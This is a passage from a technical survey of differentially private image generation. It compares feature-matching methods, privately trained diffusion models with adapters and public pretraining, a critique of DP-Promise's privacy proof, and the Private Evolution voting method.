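min over G, max over w, of Σⱼ (w(tⱼ)/w₀(tⱼ)) · |Φ̃(tⱼ) − Φ_G(tⱼ)|².

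In this formula, w₀ is the distribution the frequencies were drawn from, w is the distribution the critic chooses, Φ̃ is the noisy summary of the real images and Φ_G is the summary of the generated ones. The critic resembles a GAN discriminator, but it uses only the noisy summary of the real images, so it causes no further privacy loss. It cannot add new frequencies, because that would require using the real images again. Liew and colleagues also found that letting the critic set each weight freely did not help, perhaps because it concentrated on frequencies that contained mostly noise. They let it adjust only the spread of a normal distribution.

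At ε = 1, PEARL had an FID of 3.52 on MNIST, compared with 49.9 for DP-MERF. Without the critic, PEARL's FID was 3.79, so the critic explains very little of the improvement. The frequency range probably matters more, since Liew and colleagues ran DP-MERF with a fixed standard range not fitted to the data. PEARL also had no advantage in downstream accuracy. *Differentially Private Neural Tangent Kernels (DP-NTK) for Privacy-Preserving Data Generation* (Yang, Adamczewski and colleagues, 2023) lists 79.6% for PEARL and 80.7% for DP-MERF at ε = 1, using a small neural network as the classifier.

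### DP-HP: features in order of importance

Random features come in no particular order, so DP-MERF needs many of them, often 10,000 to 100,000. Vinaroz, Charusaie and colleagues (2021), in *Hermite Polynomial Features for Private Data Generation*, replaced them with features that have an order. For single numbers x and y, an old formula writes the Gaussian kernel as a sum

k(x, y) = Σ_c λ_c f_c(x) f_c(y), with λ_c = (1 − ρ)ρ^c,

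where the functions f_c are built from Hermite polynomials and ρ, a number between zero and one, depends on the width of the kernel. Since λ_c shrinks as c grows, the first few terms contain most of the information and the trainer can drop the rest. In a one-dimensional test, order 2 was as accurate as the best of 100 random draws of 500 Fourier features.

This works less well for images because the formula covers only one dimension. Extending it to D pixels at order C takes (C + 1)^D features, which for MNIST at order 10 is 11^784, more than any computer could store. Vinaroz and colleagues therefore combined two kernels that need far fewer features. One treats every pixel separately and needs (C + 1) · D features, but it captures how bright each pixel tends to be, not how pixels vary together. The other applies the full formula to a few randomly chosen pixels, two at a time in the image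 experiments. They redrew these pixels in every pass over the data, and each redraw required a new noisy release, so DP-HP loses part of the advantage of adding noise only once.

The saving in features also disappears. For MNIST, DP-HP used order 100 in the first kernel, which gives about 79,000 features per class by the paper's formula. In the DP-HP paper's results, averaged over twelve classifiers, DP-HP beat DP-MERF at ε = 1, by a considerable margin on MNIST. But in Yang and colleagues' list, the small neural network reached 80.1% with DP-HP and 80.7% with DP-MERF, while logistic regression reached 80.7% with DP-HP and 76.9% with DP-MERF.

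### Features from a network trained on public images

The largest improvement came from public data. *Pre-trained Perceptual Features Improve Differentially Private Image Generation* (Harder, Jalali Asadabadi and colleagues, 2022) took its features from all the layers of a network already trained to classify public images. For photographs, this network was trained on ImageNet, a large public collection. It responds to edges, textures and parts of objects, whereas a random wave responds only to raw pixel values. The method, DP-MEPF, scales each image's feature vector to length one, so the sensitivity is again 2/m. The trainer can also release the average of the squared features, which needs its own noise and uses part of the privacy budget.

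The choice of features made a large difference on CIFAR-10. At ε = 10, a classifier trained on DP-MEPF's images recognised 53.0% of real photographs, compared with 13.2% for DP-MERF. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, and training on the real photographs gave 88.3%. DP-MERF did about as well at ε = 10 as without noise, and the 2022 team concluded that its random features were limiting its performance.

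Part of this advantage comes from public data, which DP-MERF does not use. A fairer comparison is with a GAN that the team pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the sensitive images with DP-SGD. On 32 × 32 pixel faces at ε = 1, DP-MEPF had an FID of 19.0, compared with 81.3 for the pretrained GAN. On CIFAR-10 without labels, the scores were 43.0 and 74.9. The public images also need to be relevant. On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, features learned from colour photographs gave 76% at ε = 10, barely more than DP-MERF's 75%.

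The noise matters again when there are hundreds of thousands of features. With 300,000 features, ten classes, 50,000 images and the earlier noise multiplier of 9.7, the noise vector has a length of about 0.67, more than twice the greatest possible length of the signal. Without labels, the noise would have a length of 0.21 and the signal a length of up to one. The measured scores follow this pattern. As ε fell from 10 to 0.2, DP-MEPF's FID on CIFAR-10 rose from 29.1 to 226.0 with labels, but only from 38.8 to 67.3 without them. Accuracy had already fallen to 28.5% at ε = 1.

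Training for longer uses no more of the privacy budget, but it can make the images worse, because the generator eventually starts to reproduce the noise in the summary. On labelled CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, a generator trained with only the plain averages had an FID of 54.8 at its best and 198.6 at the end of training. To find a good stopping point, Harder and colleagues released a second, much noisier summary based on the features that FID uses and compared the saved generators with it. They chose a generator with an FID of 56.5 this way, using a small part of the budget.

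They also proved that the extra error due to noise shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, while known bounds on the ordinary error from a limited sample shrink only as 1/√m. With a large enough collection, the noise therefore adds almost no error beyond that from the limited sample. CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class, is evidently not large enough at small ε. The set of 200,000 faces comes much closer, with FID rising only from 17.4 at ε = 10 to 19.0 at ε = 1.

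### Features from an untrained network

Public images that resemble the sensitive ones may not exist, for instance for a rare type of scan. In DP-NTK, Yang and colleagues use a network that nobody has trained. The features of an image are the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights, scaled to length one:

φ(x) = ∇_θ f(x) / ‖∇_θ f(x)‖.

The inner product of two such vectors is the *neural tangent kernel*. It measures how far a training step on one image would change the network's output for the other, and two images count as similar if that change is large. In theory, a common kind of GAN with an infinitely wide discriminator minimises an MMD that uses this kernel. DP-NTK therefore keeps some of what a discriminator does without training one on sensitive images.

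Yang and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, with the following accuracy for a small neural network trained on the synthetic digits:

| Method | Features | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF | random waves | 80.7% | 78.3% |
| PEARL | random waves, reweighted | 79.6% | 78.3% |
| DP-HP | Hermite polynomials | 80.1% | 80.4% |
| DP-NTK | gradients of an untrained network | 86.2% | 88.0% |
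| DP-MEPF | layers of a network trained on public images | 89% | 89% |

Raising ε from 1 to 10 changes each method's score by at most about 2.5 points, and two of the scores fall. Using different features changes scores by up to 10 points. Noisy training was already ahead on this test, where a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD and without public data reached 91.6% at ε = 1 and 94.8% at ε = 10.

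DP-NTK's score at ε = 1 also shows that the length of the noise vector is only a rough guide to how much accuracy falls. Its network for MNIST had more than 600,000 weights and therefore as many features per class. By the same calculation as before, the noise was about as long as the longest possible signal, yet accuracy was only two points lower than at ε = 10. This is probably because the generator can't imitate most of the noise, which in so many dimensions points mainly in directions in which the generator can't move the average features of its images.

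On harder images, features from an untrained network worked much less well than features learned from public data. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, DP-NTK had an FID of 107, better than DP-MERF's 141 but far from the 29.1 that DP-MEPF reached with labels. Without noise, DP-NTK's FID was still 104. Yang and colleagues describe its samples as containing shapes that recall real objects. They also tried gradients from a pretrained network, which did not help much.

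### What an average leaves out

All these methods fix their features before training, so the generator gets no signal about errors that the features miss, as with DP-Sinkhorn's fixed formula. Any finite list of features will miss some errors. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Generalized Moment Matching* (2026) states that a kernel can distinguish all distributions only if it is *characteristic*, meaning that only identical distributions have an MMD of zero. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but its approximation by 10,000 features is not. Perceptual features have the same limitation in theory, though the 2022 team expected it to matter little for natural images.

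An average also contains little information about variety. Vinaroz and colleagues trained classifiers on growing numbers of synthetic images and found that accuracy hardly improved beyond 3,000 to 6,000 images, or 5% to 10% of the size of the original dataset. A generator trained without privacy on the exact kernel, batch by batch, kept improving, which suggests that the loss of variety comes from the compressed or noisy summary. The GANs did even worse, and on FashionMNIST, images from DP-GAN stopped helping after about 300.

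This loss of variety is not necessarily mode collapse. In a test on artificial data with 25 clusters of points, DP-MERF reproduced all 25 at ε = 1, while a GAN trained with DP-SGD missed some. However, DP-MERF's points appeared too closely packed within each cluster.

### DP-SWD: a bound that usually holds

Another way to summarise images is to project them onto random lines. The distance between two collections on a single line is easy to compute by sorting both sets of values and comparing them in order. The *sliced Wasserstein distance* averages this distance over many lines. *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients* (2025) explains that this avoids the heavy computation the full Wasserstein distance needs in high dimensions. *Differentially Private Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2021) introduced DP-SWD, which adds Gaussian noise to the projected values. The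 result is a smoothed version of the original distance and is still a proper distance.

The main weakness of DP-SWD is its sensitivity bound, which holds only with high probability. How much one image can change the projections depends on the random directions. In the worst case, every direction is parallel to the difference between the old image and its replacement, and each projection changes by the full length of that difference. For images of 784 pixels, the typical change is smaller by a factor of √784, or 28. DP-SWD scales its noise to a bound close to the typical value, so when the bound fails, the noise is too small for the stated ε. One version of the bound limits the probability of failure, which must then be included in δ. The other relies on a normal approximation, which is not a proof for a finite number of directions. DP-MERF's bound of 2/m holds for every draw of its random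 features.

Greenewald, Yu and colleagues (2024) returned to noisy low-dimensional projections in *Privacy without Noisy Gradients*. They gave a new privacy analysis and trained generators from the projections to avoid the tuning and convergence problems of noisy gradients.

### DP-Kernel: noise on a function

DP-Kernel adds noise to a function rather than to a finite list of features. Jiang, Sun and Yu (2023), in *Functional Renyi Differential Privacy for Generative Modeling*, observe that most private mechanisms add noise to a vector of fixed length, and they extend Rényi differential privacy to functions. They build on Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2012), who showed in *Differential Privacy for Functions and Functional Data* how to release a function privately by adding a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. The size of this noise depends on how much one record can change the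 function, measured in the norm defined by the kernel.

It helps to see where the real images enter the MMD. The term that links them to the generated images depends on them only through

h(y) = (1/m) Σᵢ k(xᵢ, y),

the average similarity between an image y and the real ones. A trainer needs the values of h only at the images that the generator has just produced. With a Gaussian process, the noise at those images is ordinary normal noise, but correlated, so that similar images receive similar noise. The trainer can then use the full Gaussian kernel without approximating it by random waves.

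In DP-Kernel, Jiang and colleagues add this kind of noise to the matching loss while the generator trains, and use Rényi accounting to add up the privacy losses. The workshop version reports a significant improvement over existing methods at ε = 0.2. Unlike DP-MERF, DP-Kernel still uses the sensitive images during training, so there is disagreement over whether it belongs to the input level or the model level.

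## Noise in the training of diffusion models, 2022 to 2026

A noisy average uses the privacy budget only once, but the generator can never recover what the average leaves out. With diffusion models, researchers returned to training on the sensitive images themselves. The basic method applies DP-SGD to the denoising loss, and most later model-level work tries to reduce the damage from the noise.

### Why diffusion models suit noisy training

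Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues introduced the method, called DPDM, in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (2022). They expected diffusion models to tolerate DP-SGD better than GANs do, partly because of the loss. A diffusion model learns by minimising a squared error, without a second network that must improve at the same pace, so the imbalance that harmed DP-GAN cannot arise.

A diffusion network also has an easier task than a GAN generator, because it produces an image over many passes instead of one. Each pass requires a simpler function, which a small network can learn in fewer training steps, and private training allows few steps. Dockhorn and colleagues tested this on artificial two-dimensional data by measuring how sharply each network's output changes with its input. The diffusion network was much smoother than the GAN generator, though such a simple example is weak evidence about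 photographs.

A sampler can also correct some of the network's errors by adding a little fresh randomness after each denoising step, which tends to pull a badly denoised image back towards a plausible one. On MNIST at ε = 1, this improved FID from 50.4 to 34.2, while downstream accuracy stayed at 94.9%.

### DPDM: averaging before clipping

In ordinary diffusion training, each image in a batch gets one random step t and one random noise vector e. Its gradient therefore varies a lot from one draw to the next. Without privacy, this averages out over hundreds of thousands of training steps. In private training every step uses up some of the budget, so DPDM draws K pairs of t and e for each image and averages the K gradients before clipping:

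gᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ ∇_θ ℓ(xᵢ, tₖ, eₖ)

where ℓ is the denoising error for image xᵢ at step tₖ with noise eₖ. The rest of the update is ordinary DP-SGD. Dockhorn and colleagues call this *noise multiplicity*. It costs no extra privacy because the clipping comes after the averaging. However large K is, each image contributes one vector of length at most C, so the sensitivity stays at C. If the trainer clipped the K gradients separately and added them up, the sensitivity would be KC. The price of noise multiplicity is computation, since every image passes through the network K times per step.

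Averaging gradients before clipping preserves more of the useful part. Suppose the useful part of an image's gradient has length 1, the random part has length 5 at right angles to it, and the clipping threshold C is 1. Clipping a single gradient shrinks the useful part to about 0.2. Averaging 32 gradients first reduces the random part to about 0.9, and clipping then leaves a useful part of 0.75. In the MNIST experiments at ε = 1, raising K from 1 to 32 improved FID from 76.9 to 34.8 and accuracy from 91.7% to 94.4%. The gains levelled off at around 32.

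The choice of noise levels also matters, because the network learns the overall structure of an image at high levels and the details at low levels. Dockhorn and colleagues compared two set-ups that differ almost only in how often they draw each level. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, a privacy budget so small that even the overall structure is hard to learn, accuracy was 84.4% for the set-up that favours high noise levels and 49.2% for the other.

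With these choices tuned, DPDM reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1, compared with 81.5% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison. On 32 × 32 pixel faces at ε = 10, its FID was 21.1, far better than the rebalanced DP-GAN's 170.8. But at ε = 1, its FID on faces was 71.8, while DP-MEPF, which uses features learned from public images, scored 19.0.

Dockhorn and colleagues also compared two ways of obtaining a private classifier. At ε = 10, a small convolutional network trained on DPDM's synthetic digits recognised 98.1% of real digits, compared with 96.4% for the same network trained directly on real digits with DP-SGD. The comparison depends on how well the direct classifier is trained. Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, reached 99.1% with a direct private classifier at the same ε. A data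 holder who wants only one classifier can therefore skip the synthetic images. Synthetic images become worthwhile when many people want to train different models, because each model trained on the real data would use up more of the privacy budget.

### How the noise grows with the model

Since DP-SGD's averaged gradient carries noise of standard deviation σC/B in each weight, the whole noise vector for d weights has a length of about

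σC√d / B.

With a batch of 4,096 images, this is 0.48σC for a model of 3.8 million weights and 2.2σC for one of 80 million. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most C, and it comes close to C only if nearly all the images pull in the same direction. (Dockhorn and colleagues write that the length of the noise grows linearly with the number of weights, but by their own update rule it grows with the square root.)

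They therefore used networks of only about 1.8 million weights, while the best non-private model for CIFAR-10 at the time had more than 100 million. Smaller networks also did better in their experiments. But research on private classifiers had found that larger models can do better, so the formula alone is not enough to determine the best network size.

The noise added to the gradients harms training less than its length suggests. In one MNIST run, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained 4.2 million weights with σ = 2.852 and a batch of 4,096. The noise vector was about 1.4 times as long as the clipping norm C, and so longer than the signal, at each of the 4,000 steps. Yet a classifier trained on the resulting digits reached 98.6% accuracy. The noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels out, while the useful parts of the gradients add up. But a developer cannot simply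 train for longer to remove the noise, because a longer run needs a larger σ to stay within the same privacy budget.

Training fewer weights improves the signal-to-noise ratio but does not strengthen the privacy guarantee. For a given σ, batch size and number of steps, ε is the same for a thousand weights as for a billion.

### Pretraining on public images

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues showed that a large model can work if it is first trained on public data. They trained a diffusion model with 80.4 million weights on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, then fine-tuned it on the sensitive images with DP-SGD. Later papers call this method PDP-Diffusion. The model learns the general features of photographs from the public data, so the private steps only have to adjust it for how the sensitive images differ.

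They also used batches of up to 32,768 images, which cuts the noise's length to 0.27σC, less than for the 3.8-million-weight model with the smaller batch. Larger batches increase the privacy loss, so σ must rise or the run must be shorter to compensate. Pretraining makes short runs possible, and one of their models needed only 200 private steps.

Two refinements helped further. The trainer averages each image's gradient over up to 128 variants, which combine different noise levels with flipped and cropped copies of the image. The trainer also samples the steps t unevenly. Concentrating training on steps 30 to 600 out of 1,000 improved FID on CIFAR-10 from 11.6 to 9.8. A pretrained model can already remove a little noise from any photograph and turn almost pure noise into something vaguely natural, so the sensitive dataset matters most at the noise levels in between, where the content of the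 picture takes shape. DPDM, which was trained from scratch, had needed more training at high noise levels.

The FID of 9.8, at ε = 10, compares with 26.8 for the best earlier method, which also used ImageNet. Without public data, DPDM had an FID of 97.7 on CIFAR-10, and its images showed no recognisable objects. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also tested whether the pretrained model was simply producing ImageNet pictures. They trained a classifier that distinguished ImageNet from CIFAR-10 with 98% accuracy, and it assigned 92% of the synthetic images to CIFAR-10.

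The paper reports that downstream accuracy rose from 51.0% to 88.0%, but much of that gain comes from how the team used the images. A single classifier trained on 50,000 synthetic images, the size of the original dataset, reached 72.9%, which is the fair figure to compare with 51.0%. Training on a million images raised accuracy to 86.0%, and combining five classifiers raised it to 88.0%. These further gains are legitimate and don't weaken the privacy guarantee. Images from the feature-matching methods had stopped helping classifiers after a few thousand, so the steady improvement with more images shows that the diffusion model evidently keeps more of the variety in the data.

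CIFAR-10 is an easy case for public pretraining because it shows everyday objects, as ImageNet does. Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph node tissue, is harder. The task is to detect tumour cells in images from a hospital that contributed no training data. At ε = 10, a classifier trained on synthetic images reached 91.1%, slightly above the 90.5% of the team's best private classifier trained on the real images. The best non-private result was 96.5%. The team had pretrained the classifier on ImageNet too, so its result is not due to the synthetic images alone.

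### Training part of a latent model

Pretraining leaves the number of noisy weights unchanged. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *DP-LDMs*, reduced it by training only part of a latent diffusion model. Their method, DP-LDM, works as follows:

1. Train an encoder, which compresses images, and a decoder, which restores them, on public images.
2. Train a diffusion model on the compressed public images.
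3. Compress the sensitive images with the finished encoder.
4. Continue training on them with DP-SGD, but change only the attention layers and the component that reads the class label or text prompt.
5. Generate compressed images and restore them with the decoder.

An attention layer controls how strongly each part of an image draws on the other parts, or on the label or prompt. Its weight matrices compute *queries*, *keys* and *values*, and the match between queries and keys determines how much of each value passes on. Liu and colleagues argue that adapting a model to a new dataset mostly requires changing which features matter. Retraining the layers that compute the features can damage what the model learned from public data, and made results worse in their experiments.

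The trained part has roughly 8 million weights, about a tenth as many as PDP-Diffusion. Working on compressed images also saves computation. Private training on CIFAR-10 took 15 hours on a modest graphics card, after 192 hours of pretraining that could be reused for three datasets. PDP-Diffusion reportedly took 1,250 hours on a faster card. The savings made it possible to generate private 256 × 256 pixel faces from text prompts, which nobody had done before at a reasonable ε.

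### A trap for models with an encoder

DP-LDM's privacy guarantee depends on training its encoder only on public images. If a data holder trained an autoencoder entirely on sensitive images, clipping and adding noise to the decoder's gradients while training the encoder normally would not guarantee differential privacy, even if only the decoder were released.

Clipping the decoder's gradients does not limit one image's influence to the amount DP-SGD assumes. The decoder's gradient for an image depends on the compressed version of that image, which depends on the encoder's weights, which depend on every image the encoder has seen. Removing one image can therefore change the gradients of all the others. Clipping limits each gradient's length to C, but a gradient that reverses direction can still change by 2C. In the worst case, the sum over a batch of B images changes by almost 2BC, while DP-SGD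 scales its noise to a change of C. With a batch of 4,096 images, the noise would be about 8,000 times too small for the worst case.

GS-WGAN's generator similarly depends on an unprotected discriminator, but its privacy accounting allows for this. For an autoencoder, the data holder can compute each image's gradient for the encoder and decoder together, clip it as one vector and add noise to all of it. Alternatively, the data holder can train the encoder on public images and then freeze it, so that the compressed version of an image depends on that image alone.

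### Low-rank adapters

Tsai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, reduced the number of trained weights further with a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The trainer leaves a pretrained matrix W unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + A·P,

where W has m rows and h columns, A has m rows and r columns, and P has r rows and h columns. Only A and P are trained, which means r(m + h) weights instead of m·h. For a matrix with 512 rows and 512 columns and r = 8, that is 8,192 instead of 262,144. One of the two thin matrices starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

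Their method, DP-LoRA, places these adapters on the query, key and value matrices of a latent diffusion model and on the matrix that combines the results of each attention layer. Leaving out that last matrix worsened FID on 64 × 64 pixel faces from 7.71 to 9.82. One of their models had only 0.47 million trainable weights. With a batch of 4,096 images, the noise at each step would have the following lengths:

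| Method | Weights trained with DP-SGD | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| DPDM | 1.75 million | 0.32σC |
| PDP-Diffusion | 80.4 million | 2.2σC |
| DP-LDM | about 8 million | 0.69σC |
| DP-LoRA | 0.47 million | 0.17σC |

On CIFAR-10, with the same type of classifier, Tsai and colleagues report accuracies of 67.8% for DP-LoRA and 51.3% for DP-LDM at ε = 1, and 74.0% and 65.3% at ε = 10. The gap narrows as ε grows, which fits the idea that training fewer weights helps most when the noise is strong. On 256 × 256 pixel faces at ε = 1, DP-LoRA had an FID of 20.0 and DP-LDM had 25.6.

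The adapters may not explain the whole gap, because DP-LoRA also uses noise multiplicity, while the published DP-LDM algorithm computes a single gradient per image. Liu and colleagues tried adapters in DP-LDM and found them slightly worse than training the whole attention layers, which they attributed to their large batches. That is plausible, since a large batch already reduces the noise, so training fewer weights helps less.

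These figures also depend on the classifier. Tsai and colleagues list 65.3% for DP-LDM at ε = 10 with one classifier and 79.6% with a larger one, a bigger gap than between the two methods.

Latent models are limited by their encoder and decoder, which are trained on public images and must process every private image. On FashionMNIST at ε = 10, DP-LoRA reached 72.7%, while DPDM, which works directly on pixels and uses no public data, reached 86.2%. Tsai and colleagues had trained DP-LoRA's encoder and decoder on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, and the pair reproduced clothing poorly. An alternative pair trained on handwritten characters turned everything into lines.

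### Choosing the public images

If the choice of public images matters so much, a data holder would like to pick those that resemble the sensitive ones. But the choice itself then depends on the sensitive images and can reveal something about them. PrivImage (2024) therefore makes the choice with a noisy query, which Gong and colleagues describe in their benchmark:

1. Train a classifier on a labelled public dataset such as ImageNet.
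2. Apply it to every sensitive image to find out which of the public labels fit.
3. Count how often each label occurs and add Gaussian noise to the counts.
4. Select the public images whose labels match the noisy counts.
5. Pretrain a diffusion model on the selected images, then train it on the sensitive ones with DP-SGD.

The labels describe content, such as "dog" or "truck", not colours or textures. The counts use little of the privacy budget because there are only about a thousand of them and one image can change only a few. In the benchmark, PrivImage selects 5% of ImageNet, about 64,000 images.

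PrivImage gives the noisy weights a better starting point but does not reduce their number. In Tsai and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional classifier, PrivImage reached 66.2% accuracy at ε = 1 and DP-LoRA 62.8%. At ε = 10, DP-LoRA was ahead, with 69.9% to PrivImage's 68.8%. PrivImage can only choose among existing public images, so it helps less when no public collection resembles the sensitive one.

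### Choosing the weights to train

Stable Diffusion and similar public models have about a billion weights and can produce much larger images than the models above. Developers who use one can skip pretraining. In *DP-SAPF* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), however, existing methods performed poorly on such a model. At ε = 10, DP-LoRA's images for CIFAR-10 gave a downstream accuracy of 13.3%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The same training without clipping and noise gave 82.4%.

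The failure came largely from a few layers. When the team left out the attention layer in the middle of the network, accuracy rose to 69.7%. The gradients there are small, so the noise easily overwhelms them, and random changes to that layer disrupt the whole image. Finding such layers by trial and error would use up more privacy budget with every trial on the sensitive images.

DP-SAPF uses one noisy measurement to choose which attention matrices to fine-tune. The trainer computes each image's combined gradient for all the query, key and value matrices, clips it to length C, averages over all N images and adds noise with standard deviation σC/N. It then ranks the matrices by the length of their noisy average gradient, keeps a fixed share of them, and trains adapters on these with DP-SGD. With face images as the sensitive data and σ = 5, selecting the matrices accounted for 0.17% of the total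 Rényi privacy loss at ε = 10 and 12.9% at ε = 1.

Training only the matrices selected by the ranking raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 74.6% at ε = 10. Training randomly chosen matrices gave only 16.2%, so training fewer matrices is not enough. Results changed little when between 20% and 50% of the matrices were trained, but results on faces collapsed at 70%. The value matrices had the largest gradients, and the ranking selected hardly any query or key matrices until the share of trained matrices reached 40%.

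However, training only the query matrices of the layers that process the text prompt is much simpler and did nearly as well. With this choice, DP-LoRA reached 72.0% on CIFAR-10, close to DP-SAPF, and 85.8% on faces, compared with 90.2% for DP-SAPF. The ranking would leave out most of these matrices, so a large gradient is a useful sign but not the only one. The ranking also slightly favours large matrices, because a matrix with more entries collects more noise, which by itself makes its noisy gradient longer.

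Restricting the training itself lowers accuracy. Without privacy noise, DP-SAPF reached 76.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.4% for adapters on all the attention layers. Most of the remaining loss at ε = 10 therefore comes from the weights the method leaves untrained, and only 2.3 points come from the noise.

It also helps to know what the public model could do before it saw any sensitive image. Gong and colleagues generated pictures from text prompts alone, trained classifiers on them, and compared the results with DP-SAPF at ε = 10:

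| Sensitive dataset | Accuracy, untuned model | Accuracy, DP-SAPF | FID, untuned model | FID, DP-SAPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 74.6% | 38.2 | 26.6 |
| Faces (male or female) | 89.6% | 90.2% | 110.0 | 23.6 |
| Retinal scans (four classes) | 25.0% | 46.2% | 239.3 | 77.9 |
| Lymph node tissue | 61.1% | 79.9% | 406.5 | 145.9 |

On faces, private training made the images far more similar to the real ones but barely improved accuracy. On retinal scans, it nearly doubled accuracy to 46.2%, which is still of little practical use. Accuracy was 50.3% without any noise, so a larger privacy budget would hardly help there.

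Private training with DP-LoRA lowered the model's score from 62.6% (first row) to 13.3%, so skipping this training would have been better. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have avoided much of the damage, and part of DP-SAPF's advantage may come from being less sensitive to such settings.

Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast collection of web images, which Gong and colleagues acknowledge may overlap with the sensitive test datasets. Differential privacy covers only the private training, so if a sensitive image was already in the public model's training data, the stated ε does not protect it against leaks from the pretraining.

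### The dispute over DP-Promise

All these methods keep the noise of DP-SGD and try to limit its effect. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove some of the noise in *dp-promise*. They argued that DP-SGD adds more noise than necessary, because diffusion training already adds Gaussian noise to every image.

The network's input at step t is, as before, xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · e. Dividing by √āₜ gives the original image plus Gaussian noise of variance (1 − āₜ)/āₜ in each pixel, which looks like the Gaussian mechanism. With pixel values between −1 and 1, replacing one image of D pixel values by another changes it by at most 2√D. The noise multiplier is therefore

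σ = √((1 − āₜ)/āₜ) / (2√D).

For 32 × 32 pixel colour images, D is 3,072. At step 900 of 1,000, āₜ is about 0.0004 and σ is about 0.45. A single noisy copy of an image then has an ε of about 11 at δ = 0.00001 under the exact condition for the Gaussian mechanism, before any reduction from random sampling. At step 500, σ is only about 0.03, which gives practically no protection.

DP-Promise therefore uses ordinary training, without gradient clipping or added gradient noise, for the late diffusion steps, where the images are almost pure noise, and DP-SGD for the early steps. Wang and colleagues treat the ordinary training as post-processing of the noisy images and add up the privacy loss of both phases.

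Gong and colleagues object in their benchmark that the training uses more than the noisy image. The network has to predict e, so the loss

‖e − e_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

contains e itself. Anyone who knows xₜ, e and t can recover the original image exactly:

x₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − āₜ) · e) / √āₜ.

The Gaussian mechanism protects an image only if the noise stays secret. Here the trainer computes each gradient from both the noisy image and its noise, which together determine the original image. The gradient is therefore not post-processing of the noisy image alone, so the privacy proof for the first phase fails. No other privacy bound applies, because the gradients in that phase are neither clipped nor noised.

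Wang and colleagues address a similar problem with class labels. They leave labels out of the first phase because unprotected labels could leak into the model through the gradients. The same reasoning applies to e.

The objection shows that the stated ε has no valid proof, so DP-Promise offers no differential privacy guarantee, and Gong and colleagues left it out of their benchmark. The objection does not establish that an attacker could recover images from the finished model, since the attacker sees only the weights and not the values of xₜ and e used in training.

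DPGEN (2022), an earlier method, had a comparable problem. It was presented as a private way to train a related kind of generator, but Dockhorn and colleagues proved that its mechanism leaks private information. Wang and colleagues themselves excluded DPGEN from their comparison for this reason.

DP-Promise and DPDM perform about equally well on simple images. At ε = 10, Tsai and colleagues list classification accuracies of 98.2% for DP-Promise and 98.1% for DPDM on MNIST, and 85.5% and 86.2% on FashionMNIST. DPDM achieves these results with DP-SGD at every step and without any public data.

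## Noise in votes on generated images, 2023 to 2026

Training a public model on sensitive images with DP-SGD can make it worse, as it did when DP-LoRA adapted Stable Diffusion to CIFAR-10. In 2023, *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* introduced Private Evolution, which does not train the model. The data holder generates many images with a public model, counts how many sensitive images have each generated image as their nearest match, adds noise to the counts, and generates more images like those with high noisy counts.

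### How Private Evolution works

The method uses only the two API operations described earlier, random images and variations. With a diffusion model, the program makes a variation by adding some noise to the image and letting the model remove it again. (This noise has nothing to do with privacy.) The full procedure is:

1. Ask the public model for n random images. These are the first candidates.
2. Pass the sensitive images and the candidates through a public image-recognition network, which turns each image x into a vector of features Φ(x), its *embedding*.
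3. For each sensitive image, find the candidate with the nearest embedding and give that candidate one vote.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every candidate's count, including counts of zero.
5. Set every noisy count below a threshold H to zero.
6. Draw n candidates with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the remaining counts.
7. Ask the public model for variations of the drawn candidates, which become the new candidates, and go back to step 2.

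In symbols, candidate z_j receives

c̃_j = (number of sensitive images x with ‖Φ(x) − Φ(z_j)‖ smaller than for any other candidate) + N(0, σ²).

Distances between embeddings work better than distances between pixels, because moving an object slightly changes many pixels but hardly changes what the picture shows. The 2023 team also compared each sensitive image with the average embedding of several variations of a candidate, rather than with the candidate's own embedding, because the next round will contain the variations.

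These methods add noise to the votes rather than the pixels, so every released image is an ordinary output of the public model, however strong the noise is. With too much noise, the wrong candidates survive and the collection contains the wrong mixture of images.

The sensitive images also never enter the generator. The data holder can count the votes on a local computer, and everything sent to the company that runs the model depends on the sensitive images only through the noisy counts. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the guarantee holds against that company too. The 2023 experiments used only models that the team ran itself.

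For labelled images, the data holder repeats the procedure for each class. This uses no extra privacy budget, because each image contributes votes to only one class.

An alternative to Private Evolution is to find cluster centres among the sensitive embeddings with an existing private clustering method, then turn those centres into images. The 2023 team tried this with embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, and got noisier images and a much worse FID than with Private Evolution. Private Evolution doesn't need to convert embeddings into images because its candidates are already images.

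### How much noise the votes need

Adding or removing a sensitive image changes one count by one, so the sensitivity is 1. Replacing an image can lower one count by one and raise another by one, so the sensitivity is √(1² + 1²) = √2. Neither value depends on the number of candidates, the resolution of the images or the size of the generator. In DP-SGD, the length of the noise vector grows with the number of trained weights.

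Since every sensitive image votes in every round, the accounting needs no correction for random sampling. T rounds with noise σ have the same privacy loss as a single release with noise σ/√T. Take the earlier noise multiplier of 9.7 (for ε = 0.5) as the total. Over eight rounds, each count needs noise with a standard deviation of

9.7 · √8 ≈ 27 votes

in every round. (The exact condition for the Gaussian mechanism lowers this to about 20, while replace-one raises 27 to about 39.)

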